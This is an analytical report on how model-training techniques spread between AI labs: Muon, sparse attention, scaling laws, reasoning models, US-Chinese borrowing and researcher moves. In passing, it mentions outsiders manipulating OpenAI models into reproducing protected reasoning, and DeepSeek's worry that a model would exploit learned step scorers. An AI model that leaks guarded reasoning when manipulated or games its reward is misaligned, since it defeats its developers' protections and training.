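The optimizer Muon is the clearest documented case of copying. It came out of a public contest to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The baseline in May 2024 was 45 minutes. On 4 October 2024, Keller Jordan's first run with Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and in December he explained the method in a blog post.

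Moonshot published its test of Muon on a 16-billion-parameter model in February 2025. In July it released a model with a trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, which made it about 8,000 times the size of the contest's model. *Kimi K2* reports training it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Z.ai's GLM-4.5, released the same month, also used Muon. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW in 2024 and first used Muon in a main model with V4, in April 2026.

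The dates are consistent with copying, because each lab followed months later and kept the name. The constants are stronger evidence. Muon's repeated matrix multiplication needs three coefficients, which Jordan found with a numerical search. He wanted the first, 3.4445, to be large because it controls how fast weak directions grow. The other two only had to keep the final strengths reasonably close to 1. Many sets of numbers would have met these requirements, and a slightly different search would have found another. DeepSeek's V4 uses Jordan's three numbers to the fourth decimal place, though it runs more rounds than his five.

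Muon also had a little-noticed forerunner. In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues published an optimizer that orthogonalized the gradients, though it applied momentum after that step and Muon applies it before. Merton described such cases, in which a published finding goes unnoticed until someone else makes it again.

Few ideas from outside the big companies have spread as far as Muon. In Wang and colleagues' survey of model architecture papers, academic work made up about a third of the papers but received less than 10% of the citations. It probably helped Muon that anyone with eight chips could check the claim in half an hour, and that Moonshot then ran the large-scale test that other labs would otherwise have had to run themselves.

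### Two sparse-attention papers in one week

DeepSeek's paper on Native Sparse Attention is dated 16 February 2025, and Moonshot's paper on Mixture of Block Attention is dated 18 February. Both methods cut a long text into blocks, score each block against the current token, and compute ordinary attention only over the tokens in the highest-scoring blocks. If a text of 32,768 tokens is cut into 64 equal blocks and a layer selects three, each token attends to 1,536 tokens, less than 5% of the text.

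Moonshot can't have developed its method in response to DeepSeek's paper, because it was already using the method to serve long requests in its Kimi chatbot when it published its own. The methods also differ. Moonshot summarizes each block by the average of its keys, which needs no new parameters, so a lab can convert an existing model and switch back to full attention if necessary. DeepSeek trains the summaries with the rest of the network. It also runs attention to the summaries, to the selected blocks and to a window of recent tokens side by side, and learns how to weight the three.

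This is the pattern we would expect from independent discovery, and it has a plausible common cause. Both companies wanted to serve very long texts on chips that read neighbouring memory much faster than scattered memory, so selecting whole blocks was an obvious compromise. Both could also draw on a block-sparse attention pattern that Google researchers had published in 2020.

Still, the two-day gap is suspiciously small. If two labs each published on a random day of the same year, the chance of their dates falling within two days of each other would be about 1%. A field that publishes so much is bound to produce some coincidences like this, and people remember them. But a lab with a finished method has a reason to publish as soon as a rival does. Merton thought that science's rewards for originality encouraged both early secrecy and premature publication to secure a claim. The papers may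 therefore have appeared closer together than the discoveries were made.

Neither design became standard in its original form. DeepSeek's V3.2, released later in 2025, selects up to 2,048 individual tokens, as do Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4. Engineers tend to choose powers of two, so a shared 2,048 is much weaker evidence of copying than a shared 3.4445.

### A mistake that several labs shared

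In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that predicted how a language model's loss would fall with more parameters, data and computation. They concluded that most of any extra computation should go into a larger network. They found that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is total computation. By this rule, a lab with ten times the computation would train a network 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text.

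Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in March 2022. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and text should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each for ten times the computation. The models of those years show how far the first answer had spread:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
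| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 65B (Meta) | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |

Four organizations, working separately, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, though their networks differed in size by a factor of three. This was a poor balance between network size and training data. Chinchilla, which corrected it, used about as much computation as Gopher and scored 67.6% on the exam benchmark MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. Labs later copied the correction as readily as they had copied the mistake. Like the manuscript editors' odd spelling, the shared mistake is good evidence of a common source,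 since four teams would hardly have chosen the same poor balance by chance.

Hoffmann's team attributed the difference mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's team had not matched to the length of each run. Other researchers later traced part of the difference to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and warmed up small models. Wang and colleagues now compare models only after each schedule has finished, because rankings partway through can reverse. They also revised DeepMind's formula, which adds separate terms for model size and data, to let the two interact. This cut the fit's average error from 0.48% to 0.13% for their Qwen3.5-style models.

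More than one lab probably discovered the correction, although it looks as if everyone copied a single discovery. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the safety organization Redwood Research, Buck writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the result before DeepMind published it. He doesn't explain how they found it. The two companies may not have found it separately from each other, since OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic only a year earlier.

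Labs copied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, then dropped it when their costs changed. OLMo 3 7B trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a larger model that performs as well.

### Reasoning models after o1

Neither copying nor independent discovery fully explains the history of reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) introduced o1, whose results drew other labs' attention. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Two charts showed o1's accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, but published no algorithm, reward or training data. It also hid the raw reasoning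 from users, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks later. The Allen Institute's paper on Tülu 3, dated 22 November, gave RLVR its name. Tülu 3 used RLVR as a last stage after other post-training and did not aim at long reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*). The R1 paper and Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5 are both dated 22 January.

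| Date | Publication | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | GRPO, with a reward model |
| 12 September 2024 | o1 announcement | on the chain of thought, method undisclosed |
| 22 November 2024 | Tülu 3 paper | PPO, with answers checked by a program |
| 22 January 2025 | R1 paper | GRPO, with rules that check answer and format |
| 22 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 paper | online mirror descent, after a warm-up on long examples |

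DeepSeek didn't take its algorithm from o1, since it had published GRPO seven months before o1 was announced. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, with no written examples of reasoning. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with such examples. Its algorithm also restarts from the latest model in each round, so it penalizes drift from the previous round's model rather than from the original one.

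Both algorithms compare an answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so neither needs a value model. Unlike Moonshot's method, GRPO then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare successes extra weight. Moonshot's method gives shorter answers a small bonus.

The labs also agree on what to leave out. DeepSeek tried and abandoned tree search, which explores many partial solutions as a chess program explores moves, and reward models that score individual steps. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and DeepSeek expected the model to exploit any learned model that scored them. Moonshot did without tree search, step scores and value models. OpenAI's announcement may even have misled outsiders, because it reported that o1's best AIME result, 93%, came from choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned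 scoring function.

All this suggests that DeepSeek and Moonshot developed their methods separately from each other and without access to OpenAI's. But o1 influenced their choice of problem. The R1 paper credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and Moonshot's paper cites it for reinforcement learning on reasoning. Rumors had begun even earlier, in November 2023, when Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school mathematics problems.

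### Knowing that something works

In this mixed case, a lab learns that a method exists without learning the method. A demonstration can be enough to start a search. Suppose a project costs $20 million, would be worth $200 million if it succeeded, and has a 5% chance of success. Its expected value is $10 million, so a careful lab would not fund it. If a rival's results raise the estimated chance to 60%, the expected value rises to $120 million and the project is worth funding.

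Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point on X in December 2024, writing that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works and extremely hard to do something new when you don't know whether it will work. If the mixed case is right, later papers should cite the earlier result but not its method, appear some months afterwards, and differ in the details. The R1 and k1.5 papers fit all three predictions. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, congratulated DeepSeek in January 2025 on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1, which is also consistent with the mixed case.

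At about the same time, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used its work, and Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, reported the same accusation from David Sacks, the White House AI adviser. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The accusation is compatible with Chen's comment, because a lab can develop its reinforcement learning method independently and still have text from a rival's model in its training data. Hiding o1's raw reasoning made it harder to copy, but outsiders could still try to extract it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes outsiders who manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning.

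### How long a secret lasts

In May 2026, Buck guessed that access to one AI company's private information was worth about as much as seeing everything semi-public, including rumors, 2.5 months early. The employees he had asked gave similar answers. His estimate covers all safety-relevant information, and he considers architecture and algorithms the least important part of it, so it is only a rough guide to how long technical secrets stay secret.

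Some secrets have lasted longer. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Buck counts ten months of secrecy for o1, from the first reports of Q* to the announcement. R1 came four months after the announcement. According to Buck, OpenAI had wrongly assumed that other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which would mean its lead was larger than it realized.

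Another way to estimate the delay is to compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, put that gap at three to six months, citing the research group Epoch AI, in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. The gap measures the models' ability rather than their developers' knowledge of methods. Buck thinks the gap makes open-weight developers' algorithms look better than they are, because many of them probably trained on the outputs of stronger models.

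Even a short lead has some value. The research organization RAND estimates that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab 2.5 months ahead on every technique would need about 20% less computation than its rivals, and a lab ten months ahead would need 58% less.

Labs and their leaders differ on the value of secrecy. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training method in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million consist of a few lines of code, and warned that spies would want them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argued in a 2024 interview that closed development gives only a temporary advantage. Amodei and Liang could both be right, since a secret that fits in a few lines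 of code can be valuable and also easy to leak.

### Gaps in the dates

Publication dates are a poor guide to who found something first. If labs hold results back for one to ten months, a paper published four months after another may describe earlier work. Papers also leave out the order of events inside a lab. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study that reconstructs how research projects developed, notes that DeepSeek places its failed attempts "in the early stages of developing DeepSeek-R1" but does not say whether they came before or after R1-Zero. So it is unclear whether DeepSeek turned to simple rules because step scores had failed or tried step scores as a later improvement.

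Even careful writers sometimes date a technique to the paper that made it famous. Raschka credits the R1 paper with introducing GRPO, but the R1 paper credits DeepSeekMath, published almost a year earlier.

Unpublished work leaves no public date. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* noted that OpenAI had a model with gold-medal results in the leading mathematics competition and would not release it for months. A closed lab may have been using an optimizer like Muon before Jordan's contest, or may have tried block-sparse attention and rejected it. The four histories come mostly from organizations that publish, so they probably overstate how much those organizations discovered first. For example, the 2022 correction to the scaling laws would look like DeepMind's alone if nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had talked about it.

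## Techniques that passed between American and Chinese labs

Citations and configuration files indicate that techniques have moved in both directions between American and Chinese labs since at least 2021, and that some have crossed twice. Both are more direct evidence of copying than publication dates, which can show only that one lab had the chance to copy another. A technical report usually cites the paper behind a borrowed technique, and an open model's configuration file gives the name of the class, the piece of code that runs the network. If a lab reuses another lab's class, the two networks do the same calculations and can differ only in their settings and parameter values.

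### Rotary embeddings and the Llama layer

Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, developed rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key. They described the method in *RoFormer* in April 2021. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published an explanation in English the same month and used the method in its GPT-J model in June. Google adopted it for PaLM in 2022 and Meta for the first Llama in February 2023, both citing Su's paper. Meta also labelled each of its changes to the original transformer with the name of an earlier model. Its label for rotary embeddings was "GPTNeo", after a family of EleutherAI models, so its engineers had probably learned of the technique through EleutherAI.

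The technique then returned to Chinese labs through Meta, together with RMSNorm and the SwiGLU feed-forward layer. Alibaba's first Qwen report, from 2023, describes following Llama's approach. DeepSeek's first language-model paper, from January 2024, describes layers that follow Llama's design, and the configuration file for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model lists its class as LlamaForCausalLM.

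The inner width of the feed-forward layer is also evidence that Chinese labs copied Meta's design. SwiGLU has three matrices where the older feed-forward layer had two, so Meta reduced the inner width from 4 times the vector length to 8/3 times, which keeps the number of parameters about the same. For vectors of 4,096 numbers this comes to 10,922.7, which Meta's code rounds up to 11,008, the next multiple of 256. Rounding up to a multiple of 64 would have given 10,944. DeepSeek's 7B model, Baichuan's 7B model and 01.AI's Yi-6B all have an inner width of 11,008.

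In November 2023, the Beijing company 01.AI caused a small dispute by releasing Yi, a model it had trained from scratch, with new names for two groups of parameters in Llama's architecture. A developer pointed out that the structure was otherwise Llama's, and the company agreed to restore the names. Some small Chinese models still use the Llama layer. Raschka finds that Nanbeige 4.1 3B, from February 2026, has the same components as Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with slightly different sizes.

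### DeepSeek V3 as a template

DeepSeek's V3 combined latent attention with a mixture of many small experts, and within a year other labs were building on it. Moonshot's case is the best documented. According to Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer, the company tested many variations on V3's design in small runs before it trained Kimi K2, and none beat the original. Moonshot was already changing the optimizer and enlarging the model, so it kept V3's structure and adjusted only the settings rather than add a third untested change. *Kimi K2* cites DeepSeek for the design, and K2's configuration file lists DeepSeek's model class, DeepseekV3ForCausalLM.

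| | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Vector length | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 128 |
| Experts active per token | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Inner width of an expert | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 675 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 41 billion |

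Moonshot based its changes on its own measurements. In its small runs, the loss fell as the number of experts grew, even though each token still used eight. Moonshot halved the attention heads although this made the loss slightly worse (doubling them had lowered it by 0.5 to 1.2%), because with 128 heads K2 would have needed 83% more computation on a text of 128,000 tokens. Liu estimates that during generation the additional experts add about 2.5 GB to the data each chip reads per step, while having fewer heads saves about 5 GB.

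Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no paper or preprint for the model, so the evidence that it borrowed from DeepSeek-V3 comes from its dimensions. ApX, a reference site, lists 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, 128 heads and a compressed attention vector of 512 numbers, all the same as in V3. Mistral halved the number of experts and doubled their width, which left unchanged both the total width (128 × 4,096 = 256 × 2,048) and the width that each token uses (4 × 4,096 = 8 × 2,048). Four matching numbers, including a layer count as unusual as 61, are nearly as strong evidence of borrowing as a citation would be. Raschka also says that Large 3 adopted V3's architecture.

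Z.ai was more critical of V3, and *GLM-5* argues that DeepSeek chose the number of heads to suit one Nvidia chip, the H800, and that the choice is wrong for other hardware. Latent attention runs in two modes, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes in an appendix. During training and while reading a prompt, every head has full-sized keys and values. During generation, each head compares its query directly with the compressed entries, which takes 576 multiplications per comparison, against 128 in ordinary grouped-query attention. Z.ai cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which leaves the amount of computation in training unchanged and saves about a third of the comparison work during generation.

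Of the 36 models with latent attention in Raschka's gallery, 28 are Chinese. Three are from Mistral, one each is from India, South Korea and Russia, and two are from American companies, the chipmaker AMD and the hosting company Fireworks. Fireworks' Ember-1 takes its whole architecture from Kimi K3, according to Raschka (2026), *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*. None of the 36 is an open model from OpenAI, Google, Meta or Amazon. American developers have adopted DeepSeek's use of many small experts more readily than latent attention. Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Arcee AI, has many fairly small experts, but its attention combines sliding windows with a gate like the one in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

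### Sparse attention in GLM-5

DeepSeek released an experimental model with learned sparse attention in September 2025, and Z.ai used the method in GLM-5 by February 2026. Like DeepSeek, Z.ai converted a finished model. It first trained the indexer, which selects the earlier tokens to read, for 1,000 warm-up steps, and then trained the whole network on 20 billion more tokens. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for that second stage.

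Z.ai compared the converted model with the original on four tests at 128,000 tokens. The converted model scored higher on two (97.0 against 95.5 and 86.0 against 79.7), tied on one, and scored lower on HotpotQA (63.0 against 66.3), where a question requires facts from several documents. The measured loss is small, but Z.ai's description of the method as "lossless by construction" is too strong, because a layer still ignores every token that the indexer doesn't select.

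GLM-5 uses a technique that reached Z.ai from Meta by way of DeepSeek. In 2024 Meta researchers proposed training a model to predict several future tokens at once. DeepSeek V3 included one extra layer for this, which can also speed up generation by drafting the next few tokens for the main model to check. DeepSeek trained the layer to look one token further ahead but used it to draft two, so the second guess was often wrong. Z.ai trained three such layers with shared parameters. On Z.ai's private prompts, with four drafting steps, GLM-5 accepted 2.76 tokens on average, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

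Of the fourteen gallery models that use DeepSeek's sparse attention, DeepSeek made one, Z.ai five and Tencent three. The rest include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and the Russian GigaChat 4. In South Korea, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining DeepSeek's indexer with gated attention, citing Qiu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team for the latter. Each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions, or 1.6% of a text of 128,000 tokens.

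### How much chip limits explain

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted exports in October 2022. The H800 has as much memory as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. This slows mixture-of-experts models more than most, because the experts for one token may sit on different chips. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four machines, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication.

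Those two measures respond directly to the export rules. Latent attention is harder to explain that way because it saves memory, which was not reduced on the H800. Its main benefit is cheaper serving of long texts, which any company would want.

Some of the labs that copied V3 had good chips. Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which have more and faster memory than the H800, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. Nvidia, which makes these chips, has also designed a mixture of experts with similar aims. Its *Think Smart About Sparse Compute* describes LatentMoE, which shrinks each token's vector before sending it to the experts and enlarges the result afterwards. This reduces the data moved between chips, and Nvidia uses the savings to add more experts.

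Moonshot did have H800s. KMJournal reports that a company representative said so in November 2025, when discussing the low training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet K2 has half of V3's attention heads, and Moonshot also removed the expert groups that DeepSeek had used to limit communication. Liu explains that K2 spreads its experts so widely that each device holds at most one, and that moving busy experts around balances the load better than grouping does. So the parts of V3 that DeepSeek had fitted most closely to its hardware were the ones that Moonshot and Z.ai changed, while the parts that save money on any chip spread widely. (Mistral's 128 heads are an exception, and may simply show that nobody there thought the number worth revisiting.)

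Scarcity probably mattered more as a motive. Liu writes that Moonshot is a small company and that V3's running costs were already near the limit of what it could afford, so K2 had to cost about the same to run. American labs with larger budgets had less reason to look for such savings early. Still, we can't know what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s, and Google researchers published grouped-query attention in 2023 without any pressure from export rules. The pressure is also changing. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, which is a reason to avoid designs that suit only one Nvidia chip.

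### American reactions to R1

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman called it impressive for its price on 27 January and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Four days later, he said on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In February, the company began showing users a fuller version of its o3-mini model's reasoning, and it released its gpt-oss open models six months after Altman's Reddit comments.

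Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay arguing for tighter controls, that V3 was the real innovation because of its handling of the key-value cache and its use of mixture of experts. He thought R1 was much less innovative, since several companies could already train such a model. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors on 29 January that DeepSeek had made advances that Meta hoped to implement in its own systems.

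Meta's next models show little of this. Llama 4, released nine weeks later, was Meta's first mixture-of-experts family, but it used grouped-query attention. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* notes that Llama 4 sends each token to only one large expert besides the shared one, while DeepSeek-V3 uses eight small ones. Nine weeks is probably too short to redesign and retrain a model, so Llama 4 is a poor test of what Meta learned.

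American open projects publicly adopted GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm. Hugging Face, the New York company that hosts most open models, began trying to reproduce R1 within days of its release and added GRPO to its training library. In February 2025 the Allen Institute replaced PPO with GRPO for Tülu 3.1, an update of Tülu 3, and it used GRPO again for OLMo 2 32B in March. GRPO is itself a modification of OpenAI's PPO, so the method passed from an American lab to a Chinese one and back in altered form.

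In the United States, the Allen Institute modified GRPO for OLMo 3 by dropping the penalty for drifting from the starting model and the division by the standard deviation. Both changes had appeared in earlier work by Asian groups, including ByteDance in China and Sea AI Lab in Singapore. Nvidia also mentions GRPO in its report on Nemotron 3 Nano.

### The exchange in 2026

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, but they used some techniques from American labs. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* finds that the experts in Moonshot's Kimi K3 work essentially like those in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot calls the layer "Stable LatentMoE" (Kimi), keeping Nvidia's term. Moonshot's linear attention builds on Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed in 2024. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, also uses a latent mixture of experts.

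American open models still trail the Chinese ones despite the borrowing. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* ranks Nemotron 3 Ultra among the best American models but outside the top tier overall. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reports that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

Two days earlier, Amazon had released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo solved 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85% at ten times the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo uses neither of DeepSeek's attention designs, but Amazon did not necessarily reject them deliberately, since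 buyers who want an American model for security or political reasons may not care where its attention layers came from.

Some American companies now also advertise that they don't train on text from other companies' frontier models. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model, from scratch and without such text, according to jianyuh's (2026) reading notes on its technical report. That rules out distillation, but Microsoft could still use other labs' published methods.

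### The unseen half of the traffic

Chinese labs publish most of the reports in this history, and those reports credit what they borrowed from other labs. DeepSeek's V4 report, for example, credits OpenAI for two techniques. OpenAI's system cards have no section on architecture, so they don't show whether OpenAI borrowed anything from DeepSeek. Amazon had also not disclosed the number of layers, heads or parameters in its Nova models as of March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*.

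Open weights only partly correct this bias. Inkling, the 975-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has a public design that anyone can compare with DeepSeek's. But Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found its model card much shorter than usual for an American lab and almost nothing of interest in its training-data document. Readers can therefore check whether Inkling uses borrowed layers, but not whether it was trained with borrowed data methods.

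Amodei's essay and Zuckerberg's remark show that the leaders of two American labs had studied DeepSeek-V3 closely, and that at least one of them intended to use what he found. If Anthropic or OpenAI had used latent attention in a closed model in 2025, no public file would show it.

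## Career records: researchers who move between labs

Closed labs publish few designs, but their researchers announce job changes on X and list them on LinkedIn. These records can show that someone who knew one lab's recipe later worked at another. They don't show what the person told new colleagues, or whether the new lab used it.

### Founders and their former employers

All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer have left Google. Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI and Niki Parmar to Anthropic. Ashish Vaswani joined Nvidia in June 2026, when it hired the team of his start-up, Essential AI. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo. Jakob Uszkoreit moved into RNA medicines and Illia Polosukhin into blockchain.

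Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. They included Dario Amodei, who had run research there, Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, whose scaling laws other labs copied, including an error in them. Amodei and Brown had also co-written a 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, which became the basis of RLHF. OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper in March 2022, and Anthropic published its own paper on RLHF for an assistant about five weeks later. The shared history probably explains much of the similarity in topic and timing. But the 2017 paper was public, so we can't tell from career records how much the founders relied on what they remembered from OpenAI and how much on published work.

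Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023. Arthur Mensch had co-written the Chinchilla paper at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on the first Llama at Meta. Mistral's first model, released that September, kept most of Llama's layer design and added grouped-query attention and sliding-window attention.

In 2025 Meta set up a superintelligence lab under Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, and hired researchers from rivals to staff it, including eight from OpenAI in about two weeks. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, compared this to a burglary in a memo to his staff. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Researchers who return bring back what they learned elsewhere, so knowledge can move in both directions even when a hiring drive fails.

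### The moves of 2026

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) describes his job as starting a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. Before joining, he had left OpenAI for the second time and founded an education start-up, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026), so his knowledge of OpenAI's methods was no longer current.

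Noam Shazeer was co-leading Google's Gemini models when he announced on 17 June that he was leaving for OpenAI, less than two years after Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and a team of researchers back from his start-up, Character.AI. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026) gives both dates. Shazeer's earlier work is already in nearly every model in this report. He wrote the 2020 paper that proposed SwiGLU and the 2019 paper on sharing one set of keys and values among all attention heads, from which grouped-query attention developed. He also co-wrote a 2017 paper on mixture-of-experts layers. Other labs adopted these techniques from the papers, without hiring him. OpenAI therefore gains mostly his unpublished knowledge, which presumably includes details of how Google trains Gemini.

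John Jumper announced two days later that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years, according to Singh's *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so his move is weak evidence of how either company trains a language model. Two colleagues who followed him are more relevant. According to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report, Alexander Pritzel worked on Gemini's pretraining and Jonas Adler on its coding ability.

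Some researchers have worked at three or more labs. John Schulman, who developed PPO at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines Lab six months later. Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines in January 2026, rejoined OpenAI, and had left again by June. Lilian Weng, another Thinking Machines co-founder, left in July and was returning to OpenAI, according to The Information. Such short stays make it hard to attribute an idea to one lab.

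### Counting the moves

Famous researchers make up a tiny share of the moves between labs. The most quoted figure on the rest comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers with its own software. The firm reported on 20 May that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

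The data come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and sometimes leave out of date. SignalFire left Meta's AI group out of its comparison of labs because LinkedIn doesn't list it separately from the rest of Meta, and left out DeepSeek and xAI because they were too new. It doesn't say how many people either ratio is based on, or whether the ratios compare numbers of people or each engineer's likelihood of moving. For example, if OpenAI had 2,000 engineers and Anthropic 500, and 40 moved from OpenAI to Anthropic while 5 moved the other way, the ratio of people would be 8 to 1, but an OpenAI engineer would be only twice as likely to move (2% against 1%). For an OpenAI engineer to be 8 times as likely to move, 160 would have to leave OpenAI for Anthropic.

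Either way, the ratio describes the balance between the two flows, but their size matters more for convergence. Ten people moving in each direction would spread more knowledge than eight in one direction and one in the other, yet the ratio would be only 1 to 1. SignalFire's retention figures are more useful for this purpose. Among employees hired at least two years earlier, 80% of Anthropic's were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% of DeepMind's and 67% of OpenAI's. Some of the third who left OpenAI surely went to companies that don't train models. The next edition, SignalFire (2026), covers six labs but does not update the ratios between them.

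*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a newer dataset from Zeki Data, a British company. Zeki compiled it from public information in August 2026. It covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies and leaves out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 60% went to three direct rivals, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

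Both firms also compared hiring with departures. SignalFire's figures, which OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* summarizes, cover engineers in general, while Zeki's cover a narrower group.

| Company | Engineers hired per departure (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 |
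| Google | 1.17 | about 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the two figures for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. Different definitions and dates may account for most of the gap. Still, anyone who quotes one figure should know that the other exists.

Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss in language and multimodal models, because 19.2% of the people who left specialized in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. This is a loss in share, but probably not in the number of specialists. If DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, as in the latest quarter, then for every 100 departures it lost 19 of these specialists and gained 31.

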